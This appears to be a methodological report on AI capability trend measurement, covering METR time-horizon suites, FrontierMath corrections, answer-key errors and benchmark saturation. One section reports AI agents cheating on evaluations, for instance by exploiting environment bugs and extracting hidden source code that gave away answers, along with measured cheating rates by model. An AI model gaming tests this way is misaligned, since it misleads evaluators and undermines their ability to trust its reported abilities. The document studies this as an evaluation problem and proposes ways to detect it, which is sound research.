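The label "with tools" also covers different set-ups. Mythos Preview could search and read the web, run code and use up to 3 million tokens per question, while another entry in LLM Reference's list had a cap of 1 million. A score without tools doesn't completely isolate the model either, because models can produce very different amounts of text while reasoning. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model produced 275 million output tokens on the firm's own set of benchmarks, compared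 with a median of 72.8 million.

Sometimes part of a model's score comes from a second model. Fable 5's safeguards can pass a question to Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in about 8% of the tasks that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and that its standing dropped significantly in tests that counted refusals as failures. A fair comparison of older and newer models must score refusals by the same rule.

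### Cheating as a scoring problem

A model can also pass a task without doing the work. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, has several people review them, and counts confirmed cheating as failure.

This rule can determine the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated such runs:

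| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or 32 months of progress at one doubling every seven months. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon. Counting the runs as failures is the most cautious of the three rules and may understate ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

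The choice also affects the slope, because models cheat to different degrees. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports that METR estimated the earlier GPT-5.4's horizon at 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure and 13 hours with it counted as success. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon therefore went through one doubling under the strict rule and more than four doublings under the lenient one.

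Current models also differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest rate, 62.8%.

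A toy calculation shows how much such differences could distort a curve. Suppose two models each succeed in 40% of their honest runs on tasks of a given length, but the first cheats in 1% of all runs and the second in 60%, and cheating always passes. If cheating counts as success, they pass 41% and 76% of runs, and with β = 1 the second model's horizon appears 4.6 times as long as the first's. If cheating counts as failure, they pass 40% and 16%, and the first model's horizon appears 3.4 times as long as the second's. At seven months per doubling, two equally able models would seem more than a year apart under either rule, with the second ahead if cheating counts as success and behind if it counts as failure.

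Gray Swan's rates should not serve as correction factors for other tests, because cheating depends on the tasks and the prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Instructions not to cheat, which in the strictest version included a warning of automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more in response to a prompt. Changing a test's wording could therefore shift a trend curve by itself.

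The practical remedy is to plot the curve twice, counting cheating as failure the first time and as success the second, and to run the latest cheating detector on the old transcripts too. Otherwise, a better detector would lower only the new scores.

### A count that grows with the search

Some trend curves count what people find with AI instead of scoring the AI itself. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 software flaws for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 115,000, roughly 2.3 times the 2025 total, which corresponds to a doubling time of around ten months.

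This is the doubling time of recorded flaws, not of AI's ability to find them. Like the count of known exoplanets, their number depends on how many exist and how thoroughly people search. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI, so the count is good evidence that AI has made the search more productive. But the count would also grow if more people used the same models, running them became cheaper, or the rules for recording a flaw changed. More computing capacity for running AI agents could also raise it.

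The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with about 700 of 50,000. If the additional flaws were mostly trivial, the share would probably have fallen, so its stability suggests that many of them matter. The stable share is weak evidence of how capable the models are, because attackers may also be using AI, and exploitation can go unnoticed.

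Injection and recovery would provide a better measure. Testers could plant known flaws in a fixed set of programs, give each model the same budget and record what share of the flaws it finds. Growth in that share would come from the models, as long as the planted flaws stayed out of their training data.

### Dividing the gain

To separate the contributions of model and set-up, a forecaster needs four measurements. Let a be the old model's horizon in the old set-up, b the old model's in the new set-up, c the new model's in the old set-up, and d the new model's in the new set-up. Then, in doublings,

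gain from the model = ½ [log₂(c/a) + log₂(d/b)]

gain from the set-up = ½ [log₂(b/a) + log₂(d/c)]

The two gains add up to log₂(d/a), the total on a curve that changed both at once. METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect supplies all four measurements for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 504 days apart:

| | Vivaria (old) | Inspect (new) | Effect of the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −0.62 doublings |
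| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +0.43 doublings |
| Effect of the model | 3.73 doublings | 4.77 doublings | |

A curve with GPT-4o's old result and Sonnet 4.5's new one would show about 4.2 doublings, with 4.3 from the better model and −0.1 from the new set-up. The set-up's net effect is small only because it lowered one model's horizon and raised the other's. When both models are measured in the same system, the doubling time is 135 days in Vivaria and 106 days in Inspect. A careful forecaster would report that range and note that Sonnet 4.5's part of the difference was not statistically significant.

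The average is least informative when the new model can use something that the old one can't. A web browser does little for a model that wasn't trained to use one, so part of the gain comes from combining the new model with the browser. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration was a benchmark without external tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has focused less on that kind of task, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

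The old model's result in the new set-up (b) is often missing because developers withdraw old models, and some are hard to fit into a new scaffold. METR would have had to change its tool-calling scaffold significantly to run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Comparing the new model (c) with the old one (a) in the old set-up still holds the set-up fixed, so evaluators should keep the old set-up working and run each new model in it at least once. The comparison may understate the new model's progress if the old scaffold suits it badly.

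Random assignment can isolate the model's effect even when people are part of the system. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This ratio of working hours does not convert directly into a time horizon.

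### When better scaffolds count as progress

One objection to separating the two is that users benefit from better scaffolds as much as from better models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the practical improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's curve missed it. The post now carries a correction because METR had tested both tools and found no significant difference. But METR's tasks run without human input, and people mostly use these tools interactively, so the tools could still have brought gains that the test can't measure.

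Whether to count such gains depends on the forecast. To forecast what companies will be able to automate, each point on the curve should show the best system available at the time, including its scaffold, with similar effort spent to draw out each model's abilities. A test for dangerous capabilities also needs the best available set-up, since a low score could otherwise reflect poor elicitation. A forecast of how fast models themselves improve needs a fixed set-up.

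Even a forecaster who wants to include scaffolds should extend the gains from models and the gains from scaffolds separately, because they may not continue at the same rate. Suppose a horizon doubled five times in two years, and one of those doublings came from giving models web access for the first time. The past doubling time is 4.8 months, but the gain from adding web access cannot be repeated. Without another improvement of the same size, the doubling time from then on would be six months, and a two-year forecast that assumed 4.8 months would be too high by a factor of two.

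## Re-measure old models when the test changes

When a test's tasks change, evaluators have to run the same models on both versions, just as they do when the scaffold changes. These models form the overlap set, and the differences between their old and new results show how the change affected the scale.

### What METR changed in January 2026

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. To make TH1.1, which has 228, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long humans take, and 13 both. METR carried over the other 102 unchanged, and they make up less than half of the new suite. The added tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or flaws that a model could easily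 exploit.

METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the original horizons were based mostly on tasks that take people eight hours or less, and that measuring rapidly improving models required much longer ones. METR also changed its evaluation software, but that had relatively little effect.

METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had a TH1 horizon. It left out models that had been withdrawn or did not fit the new scaffold, as well as some that had been far behind the best models at release and were unlikely to change the trend.

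| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth rate, TH1.1 relative to TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (three points from TH1) | 1.00 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 1.26 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.23 |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the growth rate is 26% higher, with horizons growing 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

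The unchanged doubling time of 196 days in the top row is weak evidence that the revision was harmless, because METR did not re-run any model from before 2023. It used the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for both lines, and those three points anchor the early end of each. If TH1.1 had raised the growth rate over the whole period as much as it did after 2023, the doubling time would have been about 155 days. Nobody knows whether re-running the older models would have shown this. METR did notice that a straight line fits the combined series slightly less well, as one would expect when a series mixes two scales.

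### Calibrating the new scale against the old one

METR lists both horizons for seven models:

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

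The weak models went down and the strong ones went up, so the new scale is stretched relative to the old one. A regression measures by how much. The calculation that follows is a new one from METR's figures, not METR's own. It fits

log(new horizon) = a + b × log(old horizon)

where a shifts every horizon by the same factor and b stretches or compresses the distances between models. Ordinary least squares gives b = 1.26.

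Suppose the old horizons grow along the line log(old horizon) = c + g × t, where t is time and g is the growth rate. Substituting this into the calibration gives log(new horizon) = (a + bc) + bg × t. The new growth rate is therefore b times the old one, so the doubling time is divided by b. Dividing 165 days by 1.26 gives 131 days, METR's figure for TH1.1. For the period since 2024, dividing the old doubling time by 1.26 gives 86 days, close to METR's 89.

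A constant offset could not have caused this, because a does not appear in the slope. The seven models' horizons fell by just 4% on average (geometric mean). A forecaster who compared only the averages would have concluded that the suites agree, and correcting every new horizon by 4% would have left the doubling time at 131 days.

The faster trend in TH1.1 therefore doesn't show that models improved faster than METR had thought. For the same two models, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the measured time horizons differ by 5.1 doublings on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1.

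The exact match with 131 days is partly luck. With seven models, the 95% interval for b runs from 1.08 to 1.45, which allows doubling times from 114 to 153 days. Leaving out one model at a time gives values of b from 1.18 to 1.33. Regressing the old horizons on the new ones instead, which guards against bias from noise in the old values, gives 1.28. METR also measured GPT-4o on both sets of tasks when it compared its evaluation software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to about 5 minutes, and including it raises b slightly, to 1.27.

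A more serious weakness is that nearly all of the stretch comes from the two GPT-4 versions. The estimates for the five newer models rose by 23% on average, and a regression on those five alone gives b = 1.03, which is practically no stretch. However, the five are too close together to rule out 1.26. The list has no model between 8.5 and 56 minutes, so we can't tell whether the scale stretches steadily or has a single break somewhere in that gap.

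The choice between these matters for newer models. On TH1.1, METR measured the 12-hour horizon that upset Cotra's forecast. That horizon would be about 7 hours on TH1 under a steady stretch, and nearly 10 under a constant 23%. A forecaster should trust neither conversion, because both go beyond the longest horizon in the overlap set, 320 minutes. The calibration explains the difference between two past slopes but is a poor tool for converting later results.

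A constant stretch doesn't change the ratios between growth rates, because b multiplies every rate equally. Growth since 2024 was 1.52 times as fast as growth since 2023 on TH1, and 1.48 times as fast on TH1.1, so the acceleration is about the same on either suite. Mixing the suites, by taking the 165-day doubling time since 2023 from TH1 and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 from TH1.1, would raise the ratio to 1.87, close to the doubling of pace that Anthropic's threshold refers to.

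The same is largely true of the tenfold yearly growth behind the three-year forecast mentioned at the beginning. That forecast used TH1.1, but the doubling time under TH1 for the period since 2024 was already 109 days, which is tenfold growth a year. Most of the difference from the older 7-month trend comes from starting the trend line later.

### Which suite is nearer the truth

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. It considers TH1.1 the better suite overall and accepts that the suite now estimates a slightly different quantity.

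A different mix of tasks could stretch the scale because a weak model's horizon depends mainly on its results on short tasks, and a strong model's on its results on long ones. If the new short tasks are harder for AI than old ones that take humans the same time, weak models' horizons fall. If the new long tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest, strong models' horizons rise. METR has published the data for both suites, so anyone can test this by refitting the horizons on the 102 unchanged tasks. If the stretch disappears there, the changes to the tasks produced it.

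TH1.1 gives better estimates of recent models' horizons because it has more long tasks to constrain the fit. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and is 2.3 times on TH1.1. But TH1.1 is not clearly better for estimating the slope of the trend, because most of its longest tasks have estimated rather than measured human times. People completed 6 of the 14 longest tasks in TH1 under timed conditions, but only 5 of the 31 longest in TH1.1. If the estimated times are too long, they would raise the strongest models' horizons and steepen the curve.

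Results from TH1 and TH1.1 should differ by less than their confidence intervals suggest, because the two suites share many tasks. The intervals allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the suite as roughly 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, so a good part of the intervals' width reflects which families happened to be included. This source of error pushes both results the same way. Six of the seven new horizons lie inside the TH1 interval for the same model (the exception is the November 2023 GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes against a lower limit of 4.0), and the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but this overlap doesn't settle whether changing the test affected the results.

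The paired comparison is therefore the one to use, and it shows a change in slope. It doesn't show which slope is right, because a horizon is only meaningful relative to a set of tasks. For growth since 2023, it seems fairest to report a doubling time of 131 to 165 days and to say that this range comes from the instrument alone, before any statistical uncertainty.

### FrontierMath, where the overlap is thin

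FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% at launch in July 2025 and 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Between those dates, an audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026). Models are now tested on 41 private problems instead of 48.

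Epoch AI had not expected so many faults. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed a 10% error rate when estimating how many problems were beyond current models, and Epoch regarded that rate as conservative.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the new version of FrontierMath but score higher across the board. So Epoch re-ran some older models, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch's announcement that it had filled in new scores for "a selection of notable models". A forecaster needs to know how much higher the new scores are, and for which models.

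GPT-5 Pro is one model with a score on each version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved 6 of the 48 old problems, or 13%. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which takes its numbers from Epoch's data file, reports 8 of 41 on the new version, or 19.5%, from a run in June 2026. The 7-point rise is about as large as the standard error of the new score. A second run on the old problems also gave six correct answers, though not all the same ones. Epoch had also raised the token budget by the time of the new run. GPT-5 Pro is an awkward choice as the only model linking the two versions, because its developer, OpenAI, funded the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the old 48.

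We can at least put an upper limit on the effect. In the worst case, all 19 faulty problems were among the private ones and no model could get credit for them. Then 29 of the 48 old problems worked, and a model's old score was 29/48, or 60%, of what it would have been on sound problems of the same difficulty. The launch score of 5% would become about 8%, and the rise to September 2026 would shrink from 93 points to about 89, so faulty problems can't explain much of it. GPT-5 Pro's old score would become 21%, close to the 19.5% it actually got, so the worst case may not be far from what happened.

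The same correction matters a lot over a shorter period. LLM Reference lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6% in April 2026, and Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 88% in June, an apparent gain of 48 points in two months. But the April score must come from the old version, although it appears in the same ranking as the new ones, because 39.6% is 19 correct answers out of 48 and no whole number out of 41 gives that percentage. In the worst case, it corresponds to 66% on sound problems, which would reduce the gain to 22 points, so more than half of the apparent gain could come from the revision.

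The old version would also have shown a false plateau. With 19 problems that no model could get right, the best score would have levelled off at around 60% however good the models became.

Smaller repairs can also change a curve's slope, depending on which models benefit. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two from January 2026. One fixed an error in the grading program for a problem, and Epoch re-graded the answers it had saved. The other fixed an error in a problem itself, and Epoch re-ran that problem only for models that had scored above 10%. When Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, it also re-ran only some recent, high-performing models. This saves money, and weak models would probably have gained little. But only the stronger models could gain, which can make the curve steeper but not flatter. One problem out of 48 is worth about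 2 percentage points, which is a lot for a model that scores 5%.

### Choosing the overlap set

How well an overlap set can measure a stretch depends on the number of models and, even more, on how far apart they are. In the TH1.1 data, models strayed from the calibration line by about 0.37 doublings, or roughly 30%. With that much scatter and evenly spaced models, the 95% margin on b would be:

| Overlap models | Spread over 2 doublings | Spread over 6 doublings |
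|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±3.3 | ±1.1 |
| 5 | ±0.74 | ±0.25 |
| 7 | ±0.54 | ±0.18 |
| 12 | ±0.38 | ±0.13 |
| 20 | ±0.29 | ±0.10 |

Re-measuring five models spread over six doublings is more informative than re-measuring twenty spread over two. Evaluators tend to re-run the latest few models, which are the easiest to get and the most interesting, but those results can reveal an offset and almost never a stretch. A reasonable minimum is seven models that span the whole range of the trend line, and a dozen would be better. At least two should sit near each end, so that one odd result doesn't determine the slope, and there should be no large gap in the middle like the one between 8.5 and 56 minutes. METR's data for the rest of its 14 re-estimated models may fill part of that gap.

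The models measured on both tests do not have to appear on the trend curve. METR had good reason to leave models far behind the frontier out of its trend, but they can calibrate a scale as well as any others. This helps when the early record-holders are no longer available. A small, cheap current model with a five-minute horizon can stand in for GPT-4 at the low end, although its strengths may differ from those of an older model with the same overall ability.

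An evaluator who expects to change a test suite should run the candidate tasks on every model with an announced retirement date while it is still available, even if the new suite is unfinished. METR ran its new tasks on o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 before those models became unavailable, although it had to use the old evaluation software.

If a model has been withdrawn and can't be re-run, an evaluator can re-score its saved transcripts. This is enough if only the scoring has changed, as Epoch's re-grading showed. If some tasks have changed, the evaluator can compare old and new models on the unchanged tasks, provided there are enough of them at each level of difficulty. If neither is possible, a forecaster can convert the old results with the calibration line, but only within the range that the overlap models cover, and should include the uncertainty in b in the margin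 of error for the doubling time.

If the old and new results have no usable overlap, they should stay on separate curves. Each curve still gives a slope for its own period. The size of the step between them is unknown, and drawing one line through both means assuming it is zero.

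## Find the range in which the test still measures

A test hides differences between the best models when it is saturated, and between the weakest when it is too hard. Epoch AI points out that models now pass quickly through the range in between. Forecasters need to know where that range ends, because measurements from outside it look like any others on the curve.

### What the last few percentage points are worth

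Percentage scores level off near 100%, and a common remedy is to plot the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. A score of 90% means 9 right answers for every wrong one, and 95% means 19, so going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds. Going from 50% to 55% multiplies them by only 1.2. A model at 50% would have to reach 68% to increase its odds by the same factor as a model going from 90% to 95%.

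The log-odds have no ceiling, but they rise evenly with ability only if the tasks are about equally hard. If half of a test is trivial and a model's odds of solving each remaining task are 1 to 1,000, those odds could improve thirtyfold, or almost five doublings, while the model's score rose only from 50% to 51.5%. The curve would look flat whether it plotted the score or its log-odds.

Log-odds are also unreliable when a model fails only a few tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without, so a difference of three problems changed its odds from 49 to 11.5. For a score of 49 out of 50, the 95% interval is 89% to 99.95%, or odds of about 8 to 2,000.

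Multiplying the number of tasks by 4p(1 − p) gives the number of even-chance tasks that would be equally informative. For the 50 problems, that number is about four for Astra and almost 50 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 54%. The same test can therefore be useless for comparing the leading models but still work well for weaker ones.

### Errors in the answer key

Like the faulty problems in FrontierMath, errors in an answer key put a ceiling on scores. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of questions, and a model gets no credit for answering those correctly:

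| True score | Reported score | True odds | Apparent odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 72% | 4 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 81% | 9 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 89% | 99 | 8.2 |

Between the last two rows the true odds grow elevenfold, but the apparent odds don't even double. Taking log-odds of the reported score therefore doesn't help. A forecaster who knows the ceiling c can instead use log(s/(c − s)), where s is the reported score. But the result is very sensitive to c. A reported 88% gives odds of 44 with a ceiling of 90% and 22 with a ceiling of 92%.

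As models improve, errors in the answer key cause a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If 5% of the key is wrong, those errors account for about a tenth of the marks lost by a model that answers half the questions incorrectly, and 84% of the marks lost by a model that answers 1% incorrectly.

In TheoPhysEval, several answers first counted as wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the experts' own solutions. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions that left a convention unspecified, and Chandra and colleagues allowed for the agents' different choices. If two of Astra's 49 correct answers had counted as wrong, its score would have dropped only from 98% to 94%, but its odds of a correct answer would have fallen from 49:1 to about 16:1.

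For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks. On three that draw on public sources, the physicists examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They attributed only four of these failures to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or graders that rejected correct answers, for instance when the model wrote a formula in an equivalent form.

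Their cleanest comparison comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory. After the auditors repaired 29 questions and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% with the same grader. The model's score also rose from 47% to 79% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, but that rise is harder to interpret because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The average number of accepted answers fell from about 95 to 91, so the score rose because there were fewer questions.

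Bad grading can also change how models rank. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5% before the audit, the lowest of three models, and 90.2% afterwards, the highest. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because on four of the six benchmarks the auditors checked only answers that had been marked wrong and would have missed wrong answers that received credit.

Forecasters can do a smaller version of this audit on any curve that seems to be levelling off by asking an expert to review 20 or 30 of the best model's failures. If errors in the test caused most of these failures, the plateau is weak evidence about the model's ability.

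### The time-horizon suite reaches its limit

A time horizon has no upper limit like the 100% on a percentage score, but the suite used to estimate it has few long tasks. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval covers 2.7 doublings, or 19 months of the long-run trend. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day.

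The problem had begun in February with Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

When a model fails few of the longest tasks, the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% depends largely on the curve's shape. METR's March 2026 research note shows how much this affects the estimate for Opus 4.6. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. The fit penalizes these failures heavily. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so the fit flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The test has no tasks longer than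 30 hours that could correct this shift.

To measure the effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. In the time-horizon formula, this corresponds to the slope β rising from about 0.6 to 0.9.

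In March, METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The mistake was a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and tended to lower weak models' horizons.

METR also tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. METR tested each curve by predicting a model's results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted these results best. METR's published figures use a separate slope for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information.

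The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out those tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that the horizon fell only because a few tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

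| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doublings below the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours | – |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes count as successes | 9 hours | 0.4 |
| One slope for all models | about 8.4 hours | 0.5 |
| No public tasks | 7.2 hours | 0.7 |

(The figure for a common slope comes from working backwards from a noise-adjusted result in METR's note.) All these values lie within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so none contradicts METR's estimate. But a forecaster shouldn't treat them as random scatter, because they are all below the published figure and the changes affect older models less. At seven months per doubling, leaving out the public tasks moves the newest point on the curve by about five months.

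The suite also measures poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the TH1.1 data with a flexible curve, shared by all models, for how difficulty rises with task length. The curve is nearly flat in that range, so two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For several models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside its 95% intervals. The strongest models' fitted curves hardly changed.

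A more extreme case of saturation comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures what the model can do when it must answer without writing out any reasoning. The main fit used 31 short-answer benchmarks, and Astra scored 98% or more on many of them. This fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The analysts considered this implausibly high and added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, on which they assumed that Astra would score zero. Without any new measurement, the horizon fell by three doublings, to 19 minutes.

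The assumption is reasonable for very long tasks, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, and the analysts trust only a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The 80% horizon was much steadier, moving only from 60 to 90 seconds, because the suite has plenty of tasks of about that length. When a suite is nearly saturated, a horizon at a higher success rate can be a safer basis for a trend. However, occasional failures on easy tasks pull it down.

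### A test with simulated models

An evaluator could adapt the injection tests that astronomers use, with simulated models of known horizon in place of artificial planets. METR's analysis code is public, so outsiders could try it too. The proposed procedure is:

1. Choose a true horizon and slope, and calculate the simulated model's chance of success on every task in the real suite.
2. Draw successes and failures at random from those chances.
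3. Estimate the horizon from the simulated results, using the usual fit.
4. Repeat this about a thousand times for each of a series of true horizons, from a few minutes to several hundred hours.
5. Find the longest true horizon that the fit still recovers within a chosen tolerance, such as 20%.

The random draws should reflect that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and that repeated runs on one task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Their statistical model includes both features and could generate the simulated results.

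A simplified version can be calculated exactly. Assume that the suite's tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 32 hours, and that β = 1. The simulated models also fail 5% of the tasks they would otherwise solve, whatever the length. With unlimited runs, so that chance plays no part, the ordinary logistic fit gives these results:

| True 50% horizon | Fitted 50% horizon | Error |
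|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 49 minutes | 10% too short |
| 7.2 hours | 7.3 hours | 1% too long |
| 14.4 hours | 19 hours | 34% too long |
| 28.8 hours | 77 hours | 2.7 times too long |
| 57.6 hours | about 750 hours | 13 times too long |

The fit works well up to about a quarter of the longest task's length and breaks down beyond half of it. This breakdown would look like a sudden acceleration. If true horizons doubled every 7 months, they would take 14 months to grow from 7.2 to 28.8 hours. The fitted horizons would double 3.4 times in that period, so the doubling time would appear to be 4.1 months.

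A 5% failure rate on trivial tasks is deliberately high. At 1%, a true horizon of 31 hours would be measured as 40, a much smaller error in the same direction. When METR removed the short-task failures, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, which suggests that the effect was already noticeable for that model.

Chance adds to the error even if the fitted curve has the right shape. With 20 tasks for each doubling of length and one independent result per task, the 95% interval extends by a factor of 1.6 in either direction for a horizon of 8 hours, 2.2 for 32 hours and 3.6 for 64 hours. The simplified suite has 20 tasks between 16 and 32 hours, but the real suite, TH1.1, has only five longer than 16 hours, so its range probably ends earlier.

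Simulated models behave as the programmer assumes, so this test is weaker than its astronomical counterpart, which uses real brightness data. A second test uses existing results from real models and needs no new runs. An evaluator takes a model with a horizon of about an hour, removes every task longer than an hour from the data and repeats the fit. If the horizon increases for most such models, the published horizons of the newest models are probably too long. METR used a related simulation to study errors in task lengths, which are a separate source of bias.

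A measurement beyond the test's limit is still useful as a lower bound. Recording Mythos Preview's result as "at least 16 hours" is more accurate than plotting a point at 16, but ordinary trend-fitting methods can't use a bound, so including it requires a different method.

### What the longer suite adds

The lasting remedy is to add harder tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is longer than any task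 in TH1.1, so the old suite could not have supported this result.

The new doubling time of about 110 days is almost the same as the 109 days that METR found for models since 2024 on TH1, and longer than the 89 days on TH1.1, so it does not suggest a further acceleration. The comparison is rough because the trends may cover different periods, but it makes it less likely that the fast growth seen in 2025 and early 2026 was merely a product of a saturated suite.

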